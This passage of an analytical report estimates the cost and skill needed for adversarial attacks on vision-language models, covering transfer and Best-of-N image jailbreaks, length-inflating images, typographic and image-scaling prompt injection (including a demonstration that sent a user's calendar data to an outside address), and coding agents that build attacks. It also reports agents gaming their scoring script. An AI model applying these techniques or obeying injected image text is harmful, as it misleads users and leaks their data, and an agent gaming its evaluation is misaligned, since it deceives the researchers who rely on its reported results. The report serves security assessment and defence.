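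Those low figures depend on M-Attack's very high success rates in this test. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports average success rates of 8.35% for M-Attack and 9.78% for FOA-Attack in a targeted test on four closed models. If each method's time per image stayed the same, a success would take 13 minutes with M-Attack and 33 with FOA-Attack. M-Attack would still be faster, but each success would take more than ten times as long as on GPT-5.

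Newer transfer attacks may also have removed much of the need for probing. In tests by Wang, Ma and colleagues, PRAFAttack needed 143 seconds per success on Claude 4.7 at the stricter threshold of 0.5, without querying any model. VISTA's tests did not include PRAFAttack, so the two have not been compared directly.

### Repeated random attempts

An attacker can also skip optimisation and keep trying random variations until one works. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, did this with images that contained a harmful request as text, changing the appearance of the text and the background each time. A grading model checked every answer, and people reviewed the apparent successes. With up to 7,200 attempts per request, the share of requests that eventually worked ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o was in between at 56%. Those models are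 now old, and the result of lasting interest is how success grew with the number of attempts:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the left-hand side, so the success rate rises to its square root. A rate of 25% becomes 50%, then 71%, then 84%, and each step costs ten times as much as the one before. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts with images and predicted the success rate at 7,200 attempts with an average error of 6.3 percentage points.

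The curve is an average over many requests, and a single request behaves differently. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each attempt as a trial with an unknown chance of success, which varies from request to request. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, then 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. If it is 1 in 100,000, even 7,200 attempts have only a 7% chance. A mixture of easy and very hard requests can make the average rise slowly, roughly as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) investigates this effect for repeated attempts at many kinds of task. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reported that success in Best-of-N attacks does not follow a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the tested number of attempts are risky.

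Hughes and colleagues give no costs for images. At the prices per call in VISTA's tests, 7,200 attempts would cost about $9 to $13 per request. With success rates between 25% and 88%, each success would cost at most $10 to $51, and less in practice because the attacker stops at the first success. The grader costs extra, and in Hughes and colleagues' text experiments it accounted for 95% of the bill on the cheaper models.

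A success may also be hard to repeat. When the researchers sent successful images to the same model again, the images worked only about 25% of the time on average. This is a problem for an attacker who needs the image to work later in another person's session, but it hardly matters to one who wants a single answer in their own account.

### Images that lengthen the answer

Energy-latency attacks use images that make a VLM's answer longer. The VLM writes one token at a time, so a longer answer uses more computing. The attacker needs very little feedback, because they can see how long the answer is.

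*ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered at most 5% of each image's area. The attack tries many small patches, keeps and recombines those that produce the longest answers, and then makes the best patch fainter while the answer stays long. On four open models, it increased the time per answer by 48% to 293% and the energy use by 41% to 250%. With at most 500 queries per service, it made answers from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 longer by 37.6% to 81.5%, and they took 1.82 to 2.29 times as long to arrive.

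The open-model results probably overstate the danger to a well-run product, because those models had no controls against repetition and many of the longer answers contained repeated text. An operator can also limit the damage by capping the length of answers.

Who pays for the extra output tokens depends on who submits the image and how their account is billed. An attacker who submits it from their own metered account pays for them. On a free or flat-rate account, the provider pays. If a company runs its customers' uploads through a model, the company pays. *Hidden Tail* (2025) also considers attackers who post images on public platforms, which other people later run through their own models.

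Even then, the attacker needs many victims to do much damage. Suppose that 500 queries cost 75 cents and that a normal answer costs a company 1 cent. An image that makes the answer 81.5% longer would add about 0.8 cents each time the company processes it. The company would have to process the image about 92 times before its loss equalled the attacker's spending. The image must also work with the company's own prompt, but Xing and colleagues kept the prompt fixed throughout each attack.

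Attacks that avoid queries need more access to the target model. The method in *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) requires the parameters of the target's vision encoder and of the module that connects it to the language model, so it works only against products built on open models.

Long answers are also a poor way to slow a service for other users. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found such attacks largely ineffective against modern serving systems. These systems use continuous batching, which lets a new request join the running batch whenever another finishes, so one very long answer does not hold up the rest. The operator still pays for the computing the long answer uses.

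### Rate limits, bans and monitoring

API prices don't account for the provider's countermeasures, such as rate limits. If an account allows 100 image queries a minute, VISTA-Victim can finish its 121 queries for one photograph in just over a minute. AttackVLM needs eight minutes, and 7,200 random attempts take 72 minutes. These delays wouldn't stop an attacker with one target. But 1,000 photographs at 121 queries each would take about 20 hours, so rate limits mostly hinder attackers who work in bulk.

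The limit may not matter for hill climbing, because each query depends on the previous answer. At three seconds per answer, 1,000 comparisons take 50 minutes, whichever account the attacker uses. VISTA's masked images do not depend on one another, so the attacker can send them all at once.

Account bans could cost an attacker much more than the queries. If a replacement account cost $5 and the provider banned accounts after an average of 1,000 attack queries, each query would cost an extra half a cent, nearly three times the estimated price of a call to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The extra cost would be 60 cents per image for VISTA-Victim, $4 per image for AttackVLM, $36 for 7,200 random attempts at one request, and half a cent for a transfer attack that uses a single query to check the result. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's estimate covers only the price of the calls, so VISTA-Victim's true cost also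 depends on ban rates, which their tests did not measure.

Monitoring works best against attacks that send the most queries. Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest that providers look for long series of similar queries. Hill climbing produces hundreds of nearly identical image pairs, and VISTA-Victim sends 40 copies of one photograph with different parts covered. Random jailbreak attempts should be even easier to notice, because the attacker repeats the same request and the model keeps refusing it. Attackers can make the pattern harder to see by spreading the queries over several accounts.

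The same researchers also propose training models to refuse comparisons that could guide an attack. GPT-4o mini already refused to compare harmful prompts in their jailbreak tests, so the attack got no signal. Refusing to compare photographs would be harder to justify, since asking which of two pictures shows a dog more clearly is an ordinary request. A strict monitor for similar images would also block some honest users, because a customer who submits video frames or product photographs can easily send hundreds in a row. Neither defence affects VISTA-Proxy or the other pure transfer attacks while the attacker is preparing the image, because the provider receives nothing until the image is finished.

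## Attacks that need no optimisation

A typographic attack places readable text in an image, which anyone can do with an ordinary image editor. It needs no GPU, no surrogate model and often no trial queries, so the computing cost per image is practically zero. This saves little money, because the best iterative attacks cost only about 6 cents per image. The attack mainly reduces preparation, since the attacker doesn't have to choose encoders or run research code. Its main drawback is that people and text filters can often detect the words.

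### How text in an image misleads a model

Developers train VLMs to read text in images because users ask about receipts, road signs and screenshots. That text enters the same context as the user's question, and the model cannot reliably separate words it should describe from words it should act on. An attacker who optimises pixels has to find a pattern that different encoders interpret alike. Written words already meet that requirement, so an attacker who uses them needs no surrogate model.

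Some attacks use text in an image as a false label. *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that VLMs tend to treat such text as evidence of what the image shows. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that misleading labels made CLIP classify objects as what the labels said instead of what was pictured. A year later, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked this effect to the way CLIP's encoder mixes written and visual concepts. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 real-world images with misleading words and found that the words significantly worsened VLMs' performance.

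Other attacks put a written instruction in the image, and they work only if the model both reads and follows it. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, tested this with a photograph of a tiger. Every model could report the words written on the photograph. When the words told the model to say hello instead of describing the picture, only the largest models (LLaVA-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and the GPT-4 family) complied. Only the GPT-4 models followed a harder instruction to answer as if the tiger were a cat. Greater capability can therefore make a model easier to attack, unless its developers have trained it to ignore such instructions.

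An attacker may not need to edit an image, since cameras also capture printed signs. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) cites CHAI, an attack in which text in a scene changes what a robot does, and SceneTAP, which composes text to fit the scene. Driving models have the same problem because they have to read road signs.

### Text and pixels with the same budget

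Zhu also compared a text attack with optimised perturbations on LLaVA-Next-72B. The model chose the breed of a cat or dog from four options and was right for 91.0% of 500 unaltered photographs. The text attack added a faint instruction to name a particular wrong breed, without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Two transfer attacks ran 50 or 400 gradient steps on a smaller model with the same vision encoder.

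At ε = 16/255, the text produced the chosen breed for 65.4% of the photographs, while each transfer attack did so for 4.8%. Without an attack, the model would be expected to give the chosen breed for about 3%, because it misclassifies 9% of the photographs and those errors are spread over three wrong breeds. The better transfer attack reached 11.8% when Zhu let it alter the image after the model's own preprocessing, which an outside attacker can't do.

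These transfer attacks were weak by current standards because they lacked the random crops and varied encoders that make newer attacks more successful. Zhu also reported the best result from several text sizes, so an attacker who has to guess the size should expect less than 65.4%.

### False findings on medical images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether a short instruction could make VLMs overlook cancer. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed tumours, including CT and MRI scans, tissue slides and photographs of skin. The instruction told the model to say that the organ looked healthy. The study made 594 attacks on four models:

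| Model | Tumours missed, no attack | Tumours missed, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Besides typographic attacks, the last column includes instructions typed into the prompt and instructions in a preceding image, which were less effective overall.

Two simple defences mostly failed. Reminding the models to follow the highest ethical standards cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not help the other three models. A second copy of the model, told to look for malicious content, did not protect those three either.

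*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to 100 video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding or a forgotten sponge. False text that stayed on screen throughout the clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly at the start lowered accuracy less, to 71% and 44%.

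### FigStep and the models since

On the medical images, the added text competes with the user's request. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes a jailbreak in which the image and the typed prompt work together. The image contains the forbidden request, and the prompt, harmless in itself, asks the model to fill in what the image shows. The paper describes the computing cost and the technical barrier as negligible, which seems fair. A language model first rewords the request, and the attack then makes up to five attempts, which together would cost about a cent at the price per query estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

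In the version published in 2025, Gong and colleagues report that FigStep worked for 82.5% of 500 forbidden questions, averaged over six open models, compared with 44.8% for typing the questions. People judged all the answers, and a question counted as a success if any of the five attempts worked.

The gain averaged about 38 points but varied widely. On a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, which has strict safety training, the rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. On a version built on the more permissive Vicuna-13B, it rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because that model already refused few requests.

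In a smaller test with 50 questions, typing all of FigStep's words instead of putting some of them in an image cut the success rate on the Llama 2 version from 90% to 30%. The model's safety training evidently covered typed text much better than text in pictures, which helps explain the gain. FigStep also did better than an attack with optimised pixels on MiniGPT-4, where it succeeded on 38% to 86% of requests, depending on the topic, compared with 6% to 30% for the pixel attack.

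FigStep was less effective against commercial models, raising the success rate from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o and from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V. A variant that splits the text into harmless-looking pieces reached 62% on GPT-4o and 70% on GPT-4V.

Later tests suggest that some developers have closed much of this gap. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) of the network company Cisco tested typographic attacks by sending four models 1,000 adversarial prompts, both as typed text and as black text on a white image. A judge model counted any answer with useful harmful detail as a success. On Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues report that 35.6% of the typed prompts succeeded against GPT-4o, but only 7.7% of the images did. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46.6% and 16.4%. On Mistral-Large-3 and the small Qwen3-VL-4B, legible images worked nearly as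 well as typed text.

Putting the request in an image made attacks on GPT-4o more successful in FigStep and less successful in Cisco's study. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o improved, because the tests also differed. FigStep used five attempts and a typed prompt designed to support the image, while Cisco's prompts already contained jailbreak wording that worked fairly well when typed.

In the Cisco study, success also depended on how legible the text was. The success rate rose steeply as the letters grew from 6 to 10 pixels on a 1024×1024 image, then levelled off. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the success rate on every model except GPT-4o. An attacker can control legibility in an uploaded file, but not when a camera films a sign from an unknown angle.

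### Cheap and costly jailbreaks on recent models

In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) compare attacks more broadly. They generated a dataset of 47,524 ready-made jailbreaks against open models. They sent 1,100 examples of each attack to six closed models and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers.

Three of the four attacks in the table put text in images without any gradient steps. MML disguises the request and asks the model to decode it, FC Attack draws the request as a flowchart, and CS-DJ divides it among several images and surrounds them with unrelated pictures. The fourth attack, BAP, optimises the image's pixels over about 200 gradient steps and rewords the typed prompt up to five times.

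| Victim | BAP | MML | FC Attack | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.9% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.1% | 84.6% | 71.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 56.2% | 70.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.6% | 2.8% | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.7% | 14.6% | 67.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 43.4% | 37.0% | 66.2% |

The text attacks beat BAP in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and CS-DJ beat it on every model. Even when BAP succeeded, its image perturbation may have contributed little. Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks rarely transfer between unrelated models, and PHANTOM does not separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the reworded prompt.

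FC Attack and CS-DJ cost a little to run because both use an additional language model, with its refusals removed, to break the request into parts. MML needs only ordinary text and image processing but is the least dependable of the three. Its success rate fell from 56.2% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.8% on Opus 4.7, which raises the attempts per success from about two to about 36. Over the same update, BAP's rate rose from 7.9% to 43.6%. A model update can therefore reverse the ranking of attacks, though an attacker who uses text can switch methods at little cost.

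MML's 43.4% success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a poor guide to whether a particular request will succeed. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in four of the ten harm categories, including privacy and physical safety, and more than 93% of the time in two others.

The absolute rates deserve some caution. The classifier can count a long, mostly harmless answer as a success if part of it is harmful. Empty answers count as failures, and the Claude models returned more of them than the other models did. The tests on closed models don't include the same requests typed plainly, so they can't show how many of the successes the attacks caused.

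### What it costs to hide the text

The simplest way to hide text is to make it faint, which costs nothing but doesn't work on every model. Clusmann and colleagues tried nearly black text on a black background, which fooled GPT-4o and Reka Core about as often as clear text did. Claude 3 Opus, however, missed 14% of the tumours with faint text, 69% with clear text and 35% with no attack, so the faint text probably had no effect on it.

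An attacker can also make the text look as if it belongs in the picture. In the surgical study, Zhang and colleagues showed the models ten clips with visible bleeding and added a false message that there was none. The table gives the share of answers that still reported the bleeding:

| Model | No message | Conspicuous message | Styled as device information | Small red text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
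| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |

Discreet text was usually less effective than conspicuous text, but the message styled as device information misled o4-mini-high as often as the conspicuous one. With only ten clips, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

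Image scaling can hide instructions more thoroughly. A program that shrinks an image calculates each new pixel from several old ones and may give some of them much more weight than others. An attacker who knows the weights can alter the pixels with the most weight so that instructions appear only in the smaller version, which the model receives but the user does not see.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated this method on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI agent Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, an image made Google's command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. The tool's settings allowed it to take such actions without asking the user.

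This attack requires initial setup that ordinary text does not. Programs shrink images in different ways, so Trail of Bits first had to send test patterns through each product to identify its method. The company has since released a free tool that creates the images, so identifying the method is now the main work. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, but *Chameleon* (2025) reports 84.5% for an attack that refines the image using the target's answers and 32.1% for images that stay fixed, so a reliable attack may also require querying the target.

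The amount of shrinking also matters, at least when the attacker does not tailor the image to a known program. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, trained an image generator to hide words in textured scenes such as foliage. They counted a success only if the model missed the words at 512×512 pixels and recovered them after shrinking. On four closed models, the success rate averaged 58.75% at 64×64 pixels, 17.7% at 128×128 and 5.6% at 336×336. OpenAI and Anthropic shrink large images far less than that, so this version of the attack poses little threat to their standard interfaces. The result applies less to the Trail of Bits attack, which targets the particular method of shrinking.

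Defenders can remove the disguise with simple measures. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or showing users the image the model will receive. In a separate test on an open model, comparing the text visible at several sizes cut the success rate of the foliage attack from 61.4% to 24.3%, whereas blurring and JPEG compression made almost no difference.

The last option is to bring back optimisation, with the aim of making text readable to the model while it stays hard for people and filters to read. The second part of Cisco's *Reading Between the Pixels* tested this on 50 prompts that worked as typed text but failed as tiny, blurred or rotated text in an image. It used 100 gradient steps on four surrogate encoders to make each image resemble its own text more closely. Success rose from 0% to 28% on heavily blurred images with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and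 from 0% to 16% on rotated text with GPT-4o.

A model that can read the text may still not follow it. With the smallest letters, optimisation reduced GPT-4o's reading failures from 35 to 10 of the 50 images, but refusals rose from 10 to 28 and only one more attack succeeded. An attacker who has no filter to evade would do better to skip the optimisation and use legible text.

### Goals that suit visible text

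The visibility of the text matters least when attackers jailbreak a model from their own account, because no one else needs to see the image. The obstacle is the provider's filter, and detecting text is much easier than determining whether it is harmful. In the FigStep study, a text-recognition program detected the writing in 89% of the images, but one safety checker flagged only 40% of the extracted text as harmful and another flagged 30%. A provider could block every image that contains text, but it would lose the customers who upload receipts and screenshots.

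Typographic attacks are also the obvious choice for an attacker who needs to convey exact words, such as a web address, because they can spell the words out in the image. The pixel perturbations that Liu and Lao tested almost never conveyed a phrase intact.

Getting an agent to act on a hidden instruction is harder than getting it to notice one. In the web-agent test by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the instruction in 67.7% of 300 cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 12 (4.0%). The baseline was seven cases, so the increase could be due to chance.

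Visible text is least useful when the image has to remain presentable. A website owner who wants scrapers to misdescribe a million photographs can't write a false label across each one, and a seller's product photograph would look suspicious with instructions printed on it. For both, 6 cents of computing per image is a reasonable price to avoid visible words.

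## How much expertise and labour an attack needs

Computing for a pixel attack costs 6 cents per image, so the largest expense in a small attack is usually the time of the person who sets it up. Suppose an engineer who costs $75 an hour needs a 40-hour week to get PRAFAttack running and tested. That labour costs $3,000, as much as the computing for 50,000 images. For an attacker who wants only 100 images, it raises the cost per success against GPT-6.1 Sol from 19 cents to $94. With 10,000 images, the cost per success is $1.13.

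An attacker may need less than that week, depending on what other people have released and how much of the work an AI coding agent can do.

### Inventing, adapting and running

An attacker may have to invent a method, adapt published code to a new victim or goal, or just run a finished tool. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, groups software attacks in general into similar levels. Low-level attacks use public tools and scripts, medium-level attacks use adapted or home-made ones, and advanced attacks require long analysis and new tools.

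The main image attacks fit these levels roughly as follows:

| Attack | What the attacker can start from | Skill needed now |
|---|---|---|
| Readable text in an image | An ordinary image editor | Running a tool |
| Text that appears only after shrinking | The free tool from Trail of Bits | Adapting, because the attacker must find out how the product shrinks images |
| Wrong description, using a generator | SPARK's code and weights | Running a tool at ε = 16/255, adapting at other budgets |
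| Wrong description, using an iterative attack | Published methods and public encoders | Adapting |
| Attack guided by the victim's answers | Published methods | Adapting, because the search has to work with the victim's interface |
| Exact phrase or dependable jailbreak from pixels alone, on a closed model | Methods that rarely work | Inventing |

The last row shows how much the work required depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker can build on years of other people's work to get a photograph misdescribed, but would need to do new research to make invisible pixel changes produce a particular web address.

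Ready-made tools are also becoming more common. *OpenRT* (2026) is an open-source framework for testing multimodal models, with interchangeable parts for the victim, the attack and the judge, so a user can run an existing attack on a new model without rewriting the rest. *DarkLLM* (2026) uses a language model to turn a plain-language instruction into an image perturbation. With a tool like this, only the maintainer needs to know what a surrogate is.

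### Scoring an attack by the Common Criteria

Security laboratories measure this kind of effort with a points system called attack potential. The version in Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual of an international scheme for certifying computer products (also published as ISO/IEC 18045), has five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
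| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity (access) | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

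The time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A total of 0 to 9 means that an attacker with "Basic" potential can succeed. The higher ratings are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

The scores below are this report's own estimates. In each case, the attacker uploads a photograph from their own account and wants a closed commercial chatbot to misdescribe it. The last column shows what the transfer attack would have required before anyone had published it.

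| Factor | False label in readable text | Transfer attack, published code | Same transfer attack, invented from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **0 (Basic)** | **4 (Basic)** | **17 (Moderate)** |

The label attack takes minutes and no special skill. With published code, the transfer attack takes a few days of work by someone who can install machine-learning software and tell when its output is wrong. That skill level counts as "proficient" rather than "expert". Inventing the transfer attack takes an expert about two months, though that figure is a guess. A third month would raise the total score to 20, which is rated High.

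Neither attack needs inside knowledge of the victim, since the surrogates are public and anyone can open an account. An attacker who runs published code scores 0 for equipment because one consumer graphics card is enough. O'Donoghue puts the limit for standard equipment at €10,000 in the related scheme for smartcards. An attacker who invents the attack scores 4 because the manual counts developing extensive attack programs as specialised equipment.

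Publication therefore lowers this attack's rating from Moderate to Basic. Even if the published code took a month to get working, the total would be 7, which is still Basic. Difficult access to the target would add 10 points to either attack's total, more than the points for skill and time in the middle column combined.

Guessing a short numeric passcode at an unguarded terminal takes about 42 hours on average and scores 1 point in the manual. The manual describes this attack as too easy to rate, although its table lists every total from 0 to 9 as Basic. Whichever rating applies, a false label in plain text is about as easy as an attack can be.

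The smartcard version of the method, in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), scores finding an attack separately from using it, partly because someone may publish a script. It then adds the two scores, which makes sense for a certifier who wants to know how well a product was designed. An assessment of who can attack a VLM today should leave out the effort already spent on finding the attack.

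The method rates whether an attack is possible, so an attack that works on 20% of images can get the same score as one that works on 97%. O'Donoghue criticises it for handling multi-part attacks badly. His example is an exploit of the secure area of Qualcomm chips. Finding each of four weaknesses scored only 6 to 8 points, but the attacker needed all four. An image that fools a model may likewise be one part of a fraud, and its low score is a poor guide to how difficult the rest is.

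### What released code is worth

Papers on image attacks usually give GPU times or query counts, but seldom the hours that people spent. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide an indirect measure in *AutoAdvExBench*, a test for AI agents built from defences for image classifiers. They found 211 suitable papers with public code and got the code working for 46. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours of manual work, usually because it relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions.

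These users were experts, and the code was for defences, some of it many years old. Recent attack code should be easier to run, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that available code is a finished tool.

Working code can help a great deal, even when an AI agent could write its own from the paper. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild five text jailbreaks, once from the paper alone and once with the official code to consult. The attacks succeeded 66.5% of the time on average without the code and 86.3% with it. The simplest attacks gained about 5 percentage points, while the most elaborate gained 48.6.

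The code mostly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default settings and when to retry. Code probably supplies similar missing details for image attacks, where cropping and the choice of encoders can determine whether a perturbation transfers at all.

### Coding agents as attack developers

In early 2025, AI agents were still poor at breaking defences. Carlini and colleagues gave them 51 real defences for image classifiers, with the code and 1,000 images to alter, and counted a defence as broken if its accuracy fell below half the original. The best agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11. Agents built for general coding tasks broke none, so the researchers had to write one that divided the work into four steps.

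The best agent got 31 defences to accept an image and return an answer in a usable form, and obtained gradients from 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. Half of the agent's 40 failures came before it could begin an attack, because it couldn't get unfamiliar code to work. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

The same agents did far better on 24 defences rewritten as student exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of these but only about 13% of the real ones. Price didn't limit the agents, since an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Each attempt took roughly 20 to 45 minutes on one GPU.

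Results improved within months. The later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and that several agents together broke 37%. Those models are now well behind the best. The task was harder in one respect than a transfer attack on a VLM, because the agents had to work through each defence's own code. An attacker who uses popular open encoders as surrogates starts with well-documented software that already supplies gradients. But the agents had full access to the classifiers they attacked, which made their task easier.

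By 2026, AI agents could reproduce published attacks quickly. Fang and colleagues used three agents to turn 30 text jailbreaks into working programs, with one planning, another writing the code and a third checking it. Each attack took an average of 28.2 minutes. The programs' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, with higher and lower results nearly cancelling out. The largest shortfall was 16 points.

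The 28 minutes do not include the work of building the agents' shared software, about 2,000 lines for tasks such as sending requests and judging answers. Fang and colleagues also left image attacks for future work because these need different kinds of input and different judges. Still, eight of the 30 attacks had no official code that the agents could use, and the agents rebuilt them from the text. Keeping code private apparently hinders attackers less than it used to.

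Agents have also produced new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published attacks on language models and a script that scored new ones, then let them keep trying. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that filters harmful requests. The best published attack got past it on 47.5% of 40 test requests, and the best agent-written attack did so on 80%. An attack that the agents had developed on other models succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist planted instructions. The best published method, after automatic tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

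The agents succeeded mostly by combining parts of known attacks and adjusting their settings, and rarely produced new ideas. Even with internet access, their results were much worse when they started with a single older attack instead of the whole collection. On the measure they were trying to minimise, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the collection and 2.12 with only the older attack. Published attacks therefore seem to lower the skill needed to develop new attacks as well as to repeat old ones.

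These attacks used text and needed gradients from the model under attack, which a closed VLM doesn't provide. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) comes closer to deployed products, but it didn't test image attacks either. It used an AI agent to look for reusable weaknesses in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The resulting attacks succeeded on 47.0% of new cases with one attempt each, compared with 32.8% for the best automated search. Finding them took 594 queries for Claude Code and 634 for Codex, while the other methods needed at least 826 and 917 respectively.

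On the image side, *ARMOR++* (2026) describes a system in which a VLM examines the picture and a language model adjusts the attack's settings, but its targets are deepfake detectors. No agent in these experiments built an image attack on a closed VLM from start to finish. Together, though, the experiments make it hard to believe that the task is beyond current agents. The methods and surrogates are public, and adapting the code looks like a smaller job than some that agents have already done.

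### The work left over

If AI assistance removes the need for expertise, the week of engineering described at the start of this section might shrink to two hours of supervision and $20 in model fees, or $170 in total. For 100 images, the cost per success against GPT-6.1 Sol would then fall from $94 to about $5.50. These numbers are invented, but a saving of that size is plausible for adapting published code. It is less plausible for inventing a method, since even the *Claudini* agents mostly recombined what people had already found.

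Some of the remaining work has little to do with machine learning. An agent can alter a photograph of a dog so that a model identifies it as a car, but somebody has to know which wrong description would be profitable, or which instruction a shopping agent would carry out. Choosing among methods is easier to automate. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, six of the 30 jailbreaks never worked on GPT-5.1 and one worked 94% of the time. An attacker with all 30 programs can find the most effective one by trying them, without understanding why it works.

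Checking success is harder to delegate to an agent, because agents optimise whatever score they are given. In one *Claudini* run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the evaluation, for example by searching for random starting points that happened to score well. Its score improved greatly, but its attacks worked no better on new cases. Another agent found a shortcut that satisfied the test without producing a better attack, and the researchers had to tell it to stop. An attacker who couldn't recognise this behaviour would pay for a tool that scores well but doesn't work in practice.

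Researchers who want an accurate success rate need to check the verdicts of automatic judges. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used the open-source toolkit HackAgent to make hundreds of thousands of attempts on two Anthropic models, then had every apparent success judged again. Many attackers don't need this second check. A spammer can see whether the advertisement got through, and a person who wants a forbidden answer can read it, though they may not be able to tell whether it is correct.

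Attacks also need maintenance as the target models change. M-Attack does much worse on GPT-6.1 Sol than it did on GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by researching why its gradients were inconsistent, which someone with only a finished tool could not have done. But a more routine change, adding two other kinds of encoder, gained a further 14 points.

An AI agent is well suited to trying other encoders and keeping the ones that help, because the options are known and each attempt produces a score. An attacker who can see the victim model's answers therefore needs little expertise, and that will probably remain true after a model update. If the victim model is hidden inside another company's product, the attacker may get no score, and the agent then can't tell which encoders help.

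## From a test image to a working attack on a product

In most published tests, researchers send the finished image file directly to the model and ask for a description. An attacker who targets a product faces more obstacles:

- The operator writes the prompt, and the attacker usually can't see it.
- The product may resize, compress or filter the image before the model receives it.
- The attacker may control only part of the input, such as one photograph on a web page.
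- People may notice the altered image and remove it.
- Other parts of the system may catch the wrong answer, for example by comparing it with a written product description.

The wording of a request for a description hardly matters, at least for VISTA. The type of image also matters less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on aerial images and chest X-rays. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 93% of the aerial images and 97% of the X-rays, and against Claude 3.7, on 73% and 83%. But the targets were the same as in the main tests, so a success meant that the model described an X-ray as an unrelated scene. Making the model report the wrong diagnosis would be more useful to an attacker and is probably harder.

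Many products use a model to answer narrower questions about an image. In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to change a single answer, such as the colour of a person's coat, without affecting the model's other answers. Two versions of their attack succeeded on 15.0% and 16.6% of 500 images against GPT-4, and on 10.6% and 8.2% against Gemini 2.5. The models still answered more than 91% of unrelated questions correctly, so an operator would see few signs of an attack. The low success rates may be partly due to the perturbation budget, which was half the usual size (ε = 8/255).

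### Compression, resizing and blur

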